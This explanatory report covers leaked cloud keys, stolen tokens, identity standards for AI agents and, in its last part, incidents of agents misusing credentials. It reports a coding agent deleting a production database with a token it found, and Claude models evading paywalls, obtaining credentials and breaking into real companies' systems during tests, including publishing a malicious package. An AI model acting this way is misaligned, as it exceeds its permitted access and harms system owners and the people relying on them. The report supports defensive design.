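Researchers can measure how quickly someone uses a leaked key by publishing decoys. The *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* describes how the cloud security company Orca Security put AWS keys in decoys on nine kinds of service between January and May 2023. Someone used the key on GitHub within two minutes. A key in an open storage folder went unused for about eight hours, and one in an exposed database for nearly four months. The speed evidently depends a great deal on where the key is exposed, but a handful of decoys can't give reliable averages.

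Palo Alto Networks' researchers ran a similar test on GitHub and reported in October 2023 that attackers used a decoy AWS key within five minutes of its exposure. The attackers started servers in several regions to mine cryptocurrency. AWS had found the key on GitHub and automatically restricted it, but the researchers lifted the restriction to see what attackers would do. An ordinary customer would have had some protection, at least for a key exposed somewhere AWS monitors.

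*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) used a server password instead of a cloud key. The researchers left the password in open storage folders and changed it every hour, so each login attempt showed when someone had copied it and from which network address. This let them recognise a single attacker who collected the password from one address and used it from another. In an experiment with 120 folders, Amazon warned them after nine days that two folders exposed sensitive information, which would be far too late for a key that someone uses within minutes.

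More recent decoys show that attackers want AI computing in particular. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that Pillar Security's decoy AI services recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. These decoys were open services, not leaked keys, so they measure attackers' interest rather than how quickly they use a leaked key.

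### Microsoft's signing key

The thieves in Microsoft's 2023 breach could make their own tokens, so they didn't need to steal anyone's. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major security failures, describes the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

A group that the Board linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's email service for organisations also accepted tokens signed with that key. The group used forged tokens to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary.

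Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in 2021. But it stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused an outage, so the old one still worked in 2023. By comparison, SPIRE replaces its signing key every 24 hours by default. Microsoft never established how the group got the key. The State Department, one of the victims, discovered the breach when it noticed unusual access to its mailboxes.

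This is the most serious of the three cases for a human checkpoint. Every control over the issuing of credentials, such as an approval, a policy or a register of permitted programs, depends on the issuer creating them. Here Microsoft's systems did not issue the tokens, so there was no request to refuse and no issuing record to examine. The forged tokens gave access to email, not servers. If a thief could forge tokens for a service that starts servers, the account's quota would still apply, but the thief could bypass the decision about who may use the account.

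### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is a chat assistant for company websites, owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had let it connect to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Drift stored a token for each connection.

In August 2025 a thief used tokens taken from Drift's systems on AWS to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate. The thief had gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account before taking the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, about 12 days after the copying began.

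The thief also searched the stolen records for more credentials, including AWS keys that people had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen data. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk, which both sell identity security, were also victims.

These hundreds of organisations had each decided to trust Drift, but they all depended on how well one supplier stored its tokens. The identity company Okta said the thief's attempt to use a token for its Salesforce account failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

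### Credential theft with AI agents

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in September that an attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used AI agents there to steal credentials from other organisations. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours with a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed problems as they arose and compromised thousands of credentials.

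It isn't clear how many of those credentials worked, and GitGuardian's samples suggest that many stolen secrets don't work. The speed is more worrying than the number, because an operation like this could start after a company's staff go home and finish before they return. Any defence that needs a person to notice and respond would then come too late.

*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another case from Google's report, in which an intruder used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on AI services, started servers and requested a higher quota of AI chips. The request suggests that the existing quota was limiting the intruder. It also gave the provider a chance to stop the theft, if a person or a careful automated check looked at who was asking and why.

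Hijacked AI access can lead to fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Mitchell adds that average black-market prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which suggests demand is growing faster than supply.

Some intruders run their own models instead. Google suspects a China-linked espionage group installed an openly available AI model on victims' cloud systems, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The model's requests never left the victims' systems, so no AI company could monitor it or cut it off, and only the victims and their cloud providers could stop it.

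### Which remedies would have helped?

One remedy is to make a token useless without a second secret that never travels with it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an internet standard from 2023, works like this:

1. The program creates a pair of matching keys, one private and one public.
2. When the issuer creates a token, it puts a fingerprint of the public key inside.
3. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the time, the type of request and the address it is going to.
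4. The service accepts the token only if the signature matches the fingerprint.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. NIST says this can prevent many kinds of token theft, for both people and programs. The protection fails if the program keeps the private key in the same file as the token and the thief takes both.

The second remedy addresses that weakness by keeping the private key in a security chip that signs statements but never reveals the key, so a thief can't copy it. But an intruder who controls the machine can still use the chip to sign statements for as long as the intrusion lasts.

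The third approach is to use workload identity with short-lived credentials instead of stored secrets, but companies have many secrets to replace first. GitGuardian studied data that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them automated systems for building software, and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

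| Case | Token bound to a key (DPoP) | Key held in hardware | No stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key published in code | Only if the private key stayed secret | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft signing key | No | Probably, if the thieves copied the key | No |
| Salesloft Drift | Only if the thief couldn't also reach the private keys | Yes for use elsewhere, no for use from inside Drift's systems | Partly |
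| AI-assisted theft reported by Google | For some stolen tokens | For copied credentials, but not the first break-in | Less to steal, but not the first break-in |

DPoP wouldn't have helped Microsoft, because someone who can forge a token can put the fingerprint of their own key inside it. Removing stored secrets from customers' programs wouldn't have helped either. Workload identity also depends on an issuer's signing key, so it makes that key more important to protect. Keeping the signing key in hardware is the most promising remedy in Microsoft's case, though an intruder who could send requests to the signing system could still have obtained valid signatures.

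Hardware-held keys would have stopped the thief from using Drift's tokens on another machine, and short-lived credentials would have left fewer usable tokens in storage. But Drift needed continuing access to its customers' data to work, and an intruder inside its systems could have used that access too. Narrower permissions and Okta's restriction on network addresses address this risk better than a stronger token does.

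Intrusions into trusted systems may also be becoming more common. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026) quotes Google's finding that attackers on its cloud now get in through flaws in third-party software (44.5% of cases) more often than through weak credentials. They can then collect any credentials the machine holds or use its identity directly. Removing stored secrets doesn't rule this out. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a breach in which attackers moved from a system for building software into a cloud account by abusing OpenID Connect, a standard that many companies use to avoid storing cloud keys.

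## How are AI agents given identities of their own?

Many AI agents have no identity of their own. They sign in with an employee's account or share an API key with other programs, so the records can't show which actions the agents took. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) says that private equity firms have AI assistants reading deal documents under partners' accounts, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while signed in as human adjusters. The foundation got these cases from its members and doesn't name the companies.

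Letting agents use people's accounts causes trouble in the cloud too. If an agent uses an engineer's account to start 16 servers, AWS records the engineer as the one who started them, and the company can't block the agent without also blocking the engineer.

### What an agent's identity refers to

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things an agent's identity can refer to: the model, the configured agent, the running program, and the authority somebody has delegated to the agent. Suppose the company that trains AI models runs 50 copies of an agent that repairs failed training jobs.

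The model is a file of trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The best evidence of its identity is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters it. Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, but a card doesn't prove that the deployed model is the one it describes. Customers who use a model over the internet can't check the hash, because they don't have the file.

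The configured agent is a model plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials. Evidence of its identity could be a hash of the instructions or an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's name, skills and sign-in requirements. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google created to let agents find and contact each other, uses such cards. A signature on the card shows that nobody has changed it since its publisher signed it, but no outside party checks whether the contents are true. Otsuka and colleagues think most identity weaknesses arise at this level, since an attacker can insert new instructions or steal credentials without changing the model.

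The running program is one particular copy on one particular machine. Workload identity, as in SPIFFE, provides the evidence.

Delegated authority is what a person or organisation has allowed the agent to do for them. The evidence of this authority is a signed token that can be traced to whoever gave permission.

If each of the 50 copies works on four repairs, the company has one model, one configured agent, 50 running programs and 200 delegations. People could therefore reasonably count one agent, 50 or 200. The level at which the company assigns identities also determines how much a person stops by withdrawing access.

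| Level | In the example | Evidence | What blocking it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights file | Hash of the file | Every agent that uses the model |
| Configured agent | The repair agent's instructions and tools | Signed agent card, or hash of the instructions | All 50 copies |
| Running program | One copy on one machine | SPIFFE identity document | That copy |
| Delegated authority | Permission for one repair | OAuth token | That repair |

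A request to AWS identifies the caller, but an ordinary request doesn't show which model the calling agent uses. To block a model, perhaps because a new version had behaved badly, the company would have to find every agent that used it.

### One delegation from start to finish

OAuth token exchange, a 2020 internet standard, lets one program pass authority to another. A program gives the issuer a token it holds and gets back a different one, usually for a narrower purpose.

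In this hypothetical example, an engineer named Ana asks a planning agent at 9:00 to find out why last night's training run failed and to fix it. She lets it read the logs and start up to four servers during the next hour. The company has put a gateway in front of its AWS account that checks each request.

1. Ana signs in, and the company's issuer creates a token for the planning agent. The token names Ana as the person and the planning agent as the one acting for her.
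2. The planning agent finds that one server had a faulty disk. At 9:10 it exchanges its token for a hand-over token that covers one server and that only the server agent may use.
3. The server agent sends the issuer the hand-over token, along with proof of its own identity, such as a SPIFFE document. The issuer checks both and creates a token for use at the gateway.
4. The server agent asks the gateway for one server. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and limits, then uses its own AWS role to start the server.

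| Field | Planning agent's token | Hand-over token | Server agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` (the person) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| `act` (the acting agent) | Planning agent | Planning agent | Server agent, with the planning agent listed inside |
| `may_act` (who may act next) | None | Server agent | None |
| `aud` (where the token works) | Issuer and log store | Issuer | Gateway |
| Permission | Read logs, start up to four servers | Start one server | Start one server |
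| `exp` (expiry) | 10:00 | 9:20 | 9:15 |

If P₀ is the set of things Ana herself may do, and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions in the three tokens, authority has shrunk correctly when:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃

The symbol ⊇ means the set on its left contains everything in the set on its right. The expiry times should also never move later.

Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't guarantee it, so the issuer needs rules for refusing anything wider. These rules are hard to write because OAuth permissions are usually short text labels, and each service decides what its own labels mean. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't always tell whether one is narrower than another. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, help by putting details such as the number of servers in separate fields.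 The gateway still has to count how many of Ana's four servers the agents have used, because a signed token doesn't change when an agent uses it.

The `act` field separates delegation from impersonation. Because the final token names both Ana and the server agent, the gateway's log shows that the agent started the server for her. If the token named only Ana, the log would show that she had started it herself. The token also names the planning agent. Under the token exchange standard, however, services should treat earlier agents in the chain as information only and base their decision on the person and the current agent. The standard therefore offers no way to refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it two steps earlier.

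Ana made one decision, at 9:00, and never saw the request for a replacement server. Her limit of four is the human checkpoint here. If she wanted to approve each server, the agent could use CIBA, another OpenID standard, to ask the issuer to send an approval request to her phone, even hours after she last signed in. Otsuka and colleagues say such approvals can't keep pace with autonomous agents, and the evidence on consent fatigue suggests Ana would soon be approving requests without reading them.

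### Standards in late 2026

The most widely used pieces of this arrangement already exist, while the ones that would carry authority safely across several agents are mostly drafts.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Booth and colleagues say it mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that signs in to an MCP server can use every tool there by default. If those tools included one for starting servers and one for deleting them, the server agent could call both unless the company added its own check. A tool call also carries no reference to the approval behind it, so an investigator can't easily trace a deleted server to the person whose request led to it.

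The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has a working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The group is extending workload identity to requests that pass through several systems. A program would sign each request with its own key, much as in DPoP. According to IETF notes from July 2026, the credential format still needed cleaning up and the signed-request format had seen little recent work. Brian Campbell, who works on both, suggested using WIMSE for requests inside an organisation's own systems and OAuth for requests that leave them.

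Otsuka and colleagues rate WIMSE and SPIFFE jointly as "available", meaning production-ready, but the rating fits SPIFFE better than WIMSE. They do cite one company, Block, that uses both in production alongside OAuth.

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply WIMSE and OAuth to AI agents, using existing standards rather than a new protocol. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that its section on security considerations contained only "TODO Security". By September the WIMSE group had adopted the draft and continued it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. Employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta helped write the draft, which gives it commercial weight.

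NIST also lists the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant as an emerging standard, meant for companies whose staff sign in to many services through one identity system. When an employee's agent needs an outside service, it asks the company's identity system for a grant addressed to that service, and the service issues its own access token in exchange for the grant. The company's administrators decide beforehand which connections to allow, so the employee doesn't have to approve each one. This moves the human decision from the employee to the administrators, who may understand the risk better but know less about the particular task.

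IETF (2026) minutes from 1 June report 32 recent drafts on AI agents and OAuth in six months. Someone had used Anthropic's Claude to evaluate them. Seven were about delegation, and several groups had chosen the same acronym, AIP, for different things. Participants discussed whether to combine the delegation drafts or whether it was "way too early" to do so. Another draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), would link records of what a user wanted, what authority they delegated and what the agents did.

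The large cloud companies already offer identities for AI agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, announced in 2025, lists agents in the same directory as a company's employees. Amazon's AgentCore Identity keeps a directory of agents and stores the tokens they need for outside services, and Google Cloud can give SPIFFE identities to agents on its hosting service. A company that uses all three may end up with three separate registers of agents. None of them will automatically include an agent that an employee starts on a laptop with their own account. NIST says this arrangement makes central management difficult.

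### Research proposals

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. Anyone dealing with the system could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. They consider IDs most useful where AI systems could have large effects, for example by making financial transactions.

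In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues extended OAuth and the related sign-in standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, argue that proposals like Chan's make agents easy to find but don't prove that a responsible person authorised what they did. In their system, a user first links an agent to their own biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, which is stored locally in the agent's settings. The user then proves they are a real person and registers two identities, one for themselves and one for the agent, on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. The record shows that the two belong together without revealing the user's personal details.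 The agent's ID is a unique value computed from its program. When the agent contacts a service, it supplies a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, without revealing the code. In the prototype, services could check these proofs in milliseconds.

This would catch someone who replaced the agent's program, but not hidden instructions in a web page, because the program stays the same while it reads them. If the agent uses a model hosted by another company, a proof about the agent's own program wouldn't show which model answered.

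More recent work focuses on limiting delegation. Zhou and Zhang describe SAGA, which separates permission to contact an agent from permission to have it do something, and a version of AIP that ties delegated authority to specific calls. SUDP keeps the user's credentials with a custodian, which carries out only the exact operation the user approved. ETDI has toolmakers sign each version of a tool's description. This addresses a trick the OpenID Foundation describes, in which a harmless-looking tool, such as one that supplies a daily random fact, later changes its behaviour to steal data.

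Another system in their survey, CAPMAS, uses macaroons, tokens that any holder can make narrower but not wider. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret and a piece of text into a code from which nobody can practically recover the secret. If s₀ is the code on the original token, adding a restriction c₁ gives a new code:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The planning agent could add "at most one server" as c₁ and pass on s₁ without s₀. The server agent could then add "only before 9:15" as c₂ to get s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It couldn't remove the one-server limit, because that would require s₀. The issuer knows the secret behind s₀, so it can recalculate the chain and check it.

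Agents can do this without contacting the issuer, so it is faster than token exchange. But the issuer has no record of a delegation until someone uses it, which makes it harder for a person to see who holds authority and withdraw it. A macaroon also doesn't correct a bad initial grant. CAPMAS chooses the initial permissions by matching them to the meaning of the task, and if it mistakenly allows 40 servers, the cryptography only prevents later agents from getting more than 40.

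### What governments advise

The most detailed official advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their May 2026 guidance is that each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates, and should prove that identity whenever it contacts another agent or service. Agents can then be reliably checked against the register of approved agents, and the rule against agents changing their own privileges stops a listed agent from expanding what it is approved to do.

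The guidance also says that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Starting servers that cost $100 an hour each might not count as low-risk, however reliably the agent can be identified.

An October 2025 draft from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency took a similar position, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The draft calls for short-lived tokens and a register of trusted agents, and prohibits agents from delegating privileges to each other without explicit authorisation.

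NIST has moved more slowly. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists mainly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware. The proposed project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes those from untrusted outside sources. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a conference talk on 10 November. At that point NIST was still planning the project, which is meant to produce a practical guide with working examples.

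NIST takes firmer positions in its August post, which says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates them, and warns against giving an agent someone's password. An agent that exists for ten minutes, for example, shouldn't hold a key that works for a year. The post also warns about an MCP feature that lets agents ask users for more information during a task, because an agent could ask for a password and then impersonate the user.

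NIST expects consumers to be harder to protect than companies. An online shop has no control over the agents its customers use, and if a customer has given an agent their password, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart. Credentials that would link a consumer's agent to its owner are at an early stage of development.

The OpenID Foundation wants official guidance to set maximum lifetimes, usually of minutes, for agents' tokens. Its members have seen agents in live systems using tokens that last four months. It also wants AI companies to stop depending on API keys for access to their models. The foundation said that, as of March 2026, most such services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key for direct access. OpenAI now also accepts SPIFFE tokens.

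### How many organisations do this?

The most quoted figures come from *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and AI agents. It found that 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite the survey without giving its sample size or the wording of its questions. They say the other 78.1% use shared keys or borrowed human credentials, which would put borrowed credentials at 32.5%. That figure is right only if respondents could choose just one answer, and many companies probably use different methods for different agents.

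A later survey found much better results. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 54.5% of organisations require a unique identity for each agent and enforce the rule. Another 32.2% have the rule but don't enforce it consistently, and only 3% acknowledge that their agents share or inherit credentials. Cequence Security, another vendor, surveyed the 202 IT and security leaders with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*.

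With 202 respondents, chance could move the 54.5% by about seven points, far too little to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is who answered the survey. In the same survey, 94% were confident that their agents didn't have excessive access, but only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access. Leaders this optimistic about permissions may also be optimistic about identities. Gravitee likewise found that organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents but, on average, actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.

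Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, fit the lower figure better. One, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), finds that agents often borrow human or shared identities. The survey covered 228 IT and security professionals, and 41% of their organisations already used agents for infrastructure and IT operations, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Agents doing this work are the most likely to have permission to start servers.

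The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the other survey, which the identity company Strata commissioned, 44% of respondents used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 43% user names and passwords. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. The other 79% couldn't reliably follow the six agencies' advice to refuse unlisted agents, because an out-of-date list would block newly approved agents and might admit retired ones.

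Probably between a fifth and a half of organisations give most of their agents separate identities. A separate identity isn't necessarily well controlled. In the Cequence survey, only 34.2% checked an agent's permission when it tried to act, as the gateway does in Ana's example. The rest relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they had set once.

### Can better standards meet the objections?

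Otsuka and colleagues argue that engineering alone won't close the gaps in agent identity. They are probably right about agents' behaviour, but too pessimistic about delegation.

One complaint about delegation is that no protocol in use can prove, after three or four steps, which person authorised which agent to do what. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal assistant, then to a specialised agent and on to an outside company's agent, so that the final service may receive only the last agent's name. This is mostly a problem of formats and agreement. Token exchange can already list earlier agents, and macaroons can stop authority from growing as it is passed on. A standard could combine the two and require services to check the entire chain.

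Getting organisations to trust each other's issuers is harder. If Ana's agent hires an agent at another company, the cloud provider needs a reason to trust both companies' signatures. The OpenID Foundation suggests OpenID Federation, in which authorities that both sides trust vouch for issuers and publish their keys. Even a perfect record leading back to Ana wouldn't settle whether she, her employer or the agent's developer should pay for a mistake. Otsuka and colleagues say no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and a technical standard can't supply one.

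A model's weights are a file, so a company can run hundreds of copies of an agent under the same credential. Giving each copy its own workload identity distinguishes them, and if each copy's key stays inside a security chip, copying the agent's files doesn't copy its credential. Otsuka and colleagues point out that someone can set up the same protected hardware on many machines, but an issuer would still have to accept each new machine and could limit the number. These measures only partly solve the problem, because no standard can stop someone who has the weights from running them on their own hardware without a credential.

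The six agencies recommend having several agents agree before a moderately risky action, but copies weaken this safeguard too. If three approving agents are copies of one model, a hidden instruction that misleads one will probably mislead all three, but their three valid workload identities would make the approvals look independent. Evidence about the model would reveal the problem, which is a good reason to record all four levels of identity instead of only the running program.

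Standards can't resolve the objection that an agent may behave differently each time, even with the same model and instructions, because a valid credential shows only which agent is calling. One reply is that people are unpredictable too, and companies still give them accounts. However, an employee who behaves strangely usually does so at human speed and in one place, while a misled agent may have 50 copies reading the same malicious web page.

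Another approach is to attach rules of behaviour to the identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe "agent behavioral contracts", which state what an agent must and must not do and can shut the agent down if it breaks a rule. These contracts can catch forbidden actions, but not permitted ones taken for a bad reason. For example, if the server agent is allowed to start one server, it could start that server for an attacker without breaking its contract.

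Otsuka and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no credential with a confidence score that falls as an agent's actions diverge from its stated purpose. The score could warn people about gradual changes before an agent breaks a rule. It would do less against a sudden attack, because an agent that had behaved well for a year would still have a high score when it read a malicious page, and could start servers before the score fell.

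## What have AI agents done with credentials?

AI agents have used valid credentials in ways nobody intended, and in one case an agent deleted a company's live database. They have also obtained new credentials from real websites, mostly during safety tests. In other tests, they have taken over machines set up for the purpose and started working copies of AI models there, without needing a cloud account. There seems to be no published case of an agent opening a cloud account, paying for a server and keeping itself running there on its own initiative.

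### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, the hosting company whose account Google Cloud suspended a month later.

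The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. To fix a credential mismatch, the agent set out to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using.

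The volume's backups appeared to be lost with it, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules against destructive actions. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards. However, a wrong guess about staging fits the facts.

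Crane feared a permanent loss when writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway did recover it, though PocketOS's customers still lost a working weekend. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own post about the case, that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure, and according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

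### Which control failed?

The failures were in how the token was scoped and stored, and there was no approval step to catch the mistake. Railway issued the token as designed, to someone entitled to create it.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited in scope. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, or for one project and environment, and that PocketOS had the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

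The narrower tokens work only in certain places, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests limits on what they can do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live service, so even a token restricted to the production environment could probably have deleted the production database. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion. Railway offered such detailed permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside apps. Other Railway customers responded to the case by asking for more narrowly scoped keys in a forum thread started by the user sungkhum.

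Crane says PocketOS would never have kept the token in that file if it had known what the token could do. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would still have been the easier protection, because it would have prevented misuse however broad the token's permissions were.

Railway did not require approval for the deletion, and Cursor's approval controls did not prevent it. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface carried out the same deletion immediately. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added written rules, but those rules were only instructions to the model. Crane argues that the service that receives a request must enforce the rules, and the case supports this. Nobody could have noticed the problem and revoked the token within nine seconds.

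Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. The delay is a good remedy because it works even if nobody predicted the mistake, but it's unclear which deletions it covers. In the undated support thread *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham asked Railway to restore a whole project and was told that deletions made through the command line or programming interface are immediate and permanent. Either the thread is older than the change, or the change covers volumes but not whole projects.

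The delay also applies only to deleting the disk itself, not the data on it. *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* concerns another customer, who had deleted data inside a running database. Railway replied that this was very different from PocketOS's situation. An agent with the database password could therefore cause a similar loss without triggering the delay.

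The PocketOS agent destroyed data and didn't seek computing power. But if the token worked for every operation, as Crane says, the agent could also have used it to start new programs on Railway at PocketOS's expense. It wouldn't have needed its own account, identity check or payment card, because people had already dealt with all three.

### Found credentials in tests and internal use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports similar behaviour by Claude models and sorts the cases into four categories, two of which concern access. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

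Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the report is hard to use as a measure of risk. It doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

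Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations over a total of six runs. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model recognised at some point that the system was real but continued. In a separate run, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application, partly with credentials it found, and stopped after concluding that the target was real.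 Neither of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the activity.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. Its September reassessment called the actions misaligned. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The reassessment also says the models never strayed from the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

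This argument matters more for judging the models than for judging credentials as a control, because the companies' systems accepted the credentials whether or not the model believed the companies were real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also reports low rates. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and raised a helper agent's permissions in fewer than 0.01%. At a million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 daily cases of each kind.

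The same summary compares how often models took destructive actions in programming tasks when testers had written the beginning of the response for them. Mythos Preview did so 18–25% of the time and Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, 40–48%. These tests push a model towards harm, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. The gap suggests that developers can reduce the problem through training, though not to zero.

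### New tokens and accounts

An agent that finds no suitable credential can sometimes obtain a new one. Claude did this during ordinary work at Anthropic, in a case that is probably among those in the company's October report. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had taken vote counts from a Georgia state website. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), that the model was collecting public data for a statistics project and, without being asked, requested a token to query a dashboard that normally costs money. An old version of the site issued such tokens to visitors. Claude did not obtain the records of individual voters.

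Georgia officials dispute the account and say the information was free on the state's public data site, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If so, nobody needed to pay the fee that Claude avoided. Either way, the website's software issued a credential because an AI agent asked for one, and no person at Anthropic or in Georgia made that decision.

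The most elaborate case of an agent opening accounts comes from Anthropic's July review. Mythos 5 was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, which it took to be part of the exercise. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that accepted it, opened both accounts and published the package.

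The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems, so in a single run it both opened a new account and misused someone else's valid credentials. The phone number requirement and the lack of money delayed Claude only until it found a provider with looser rules.

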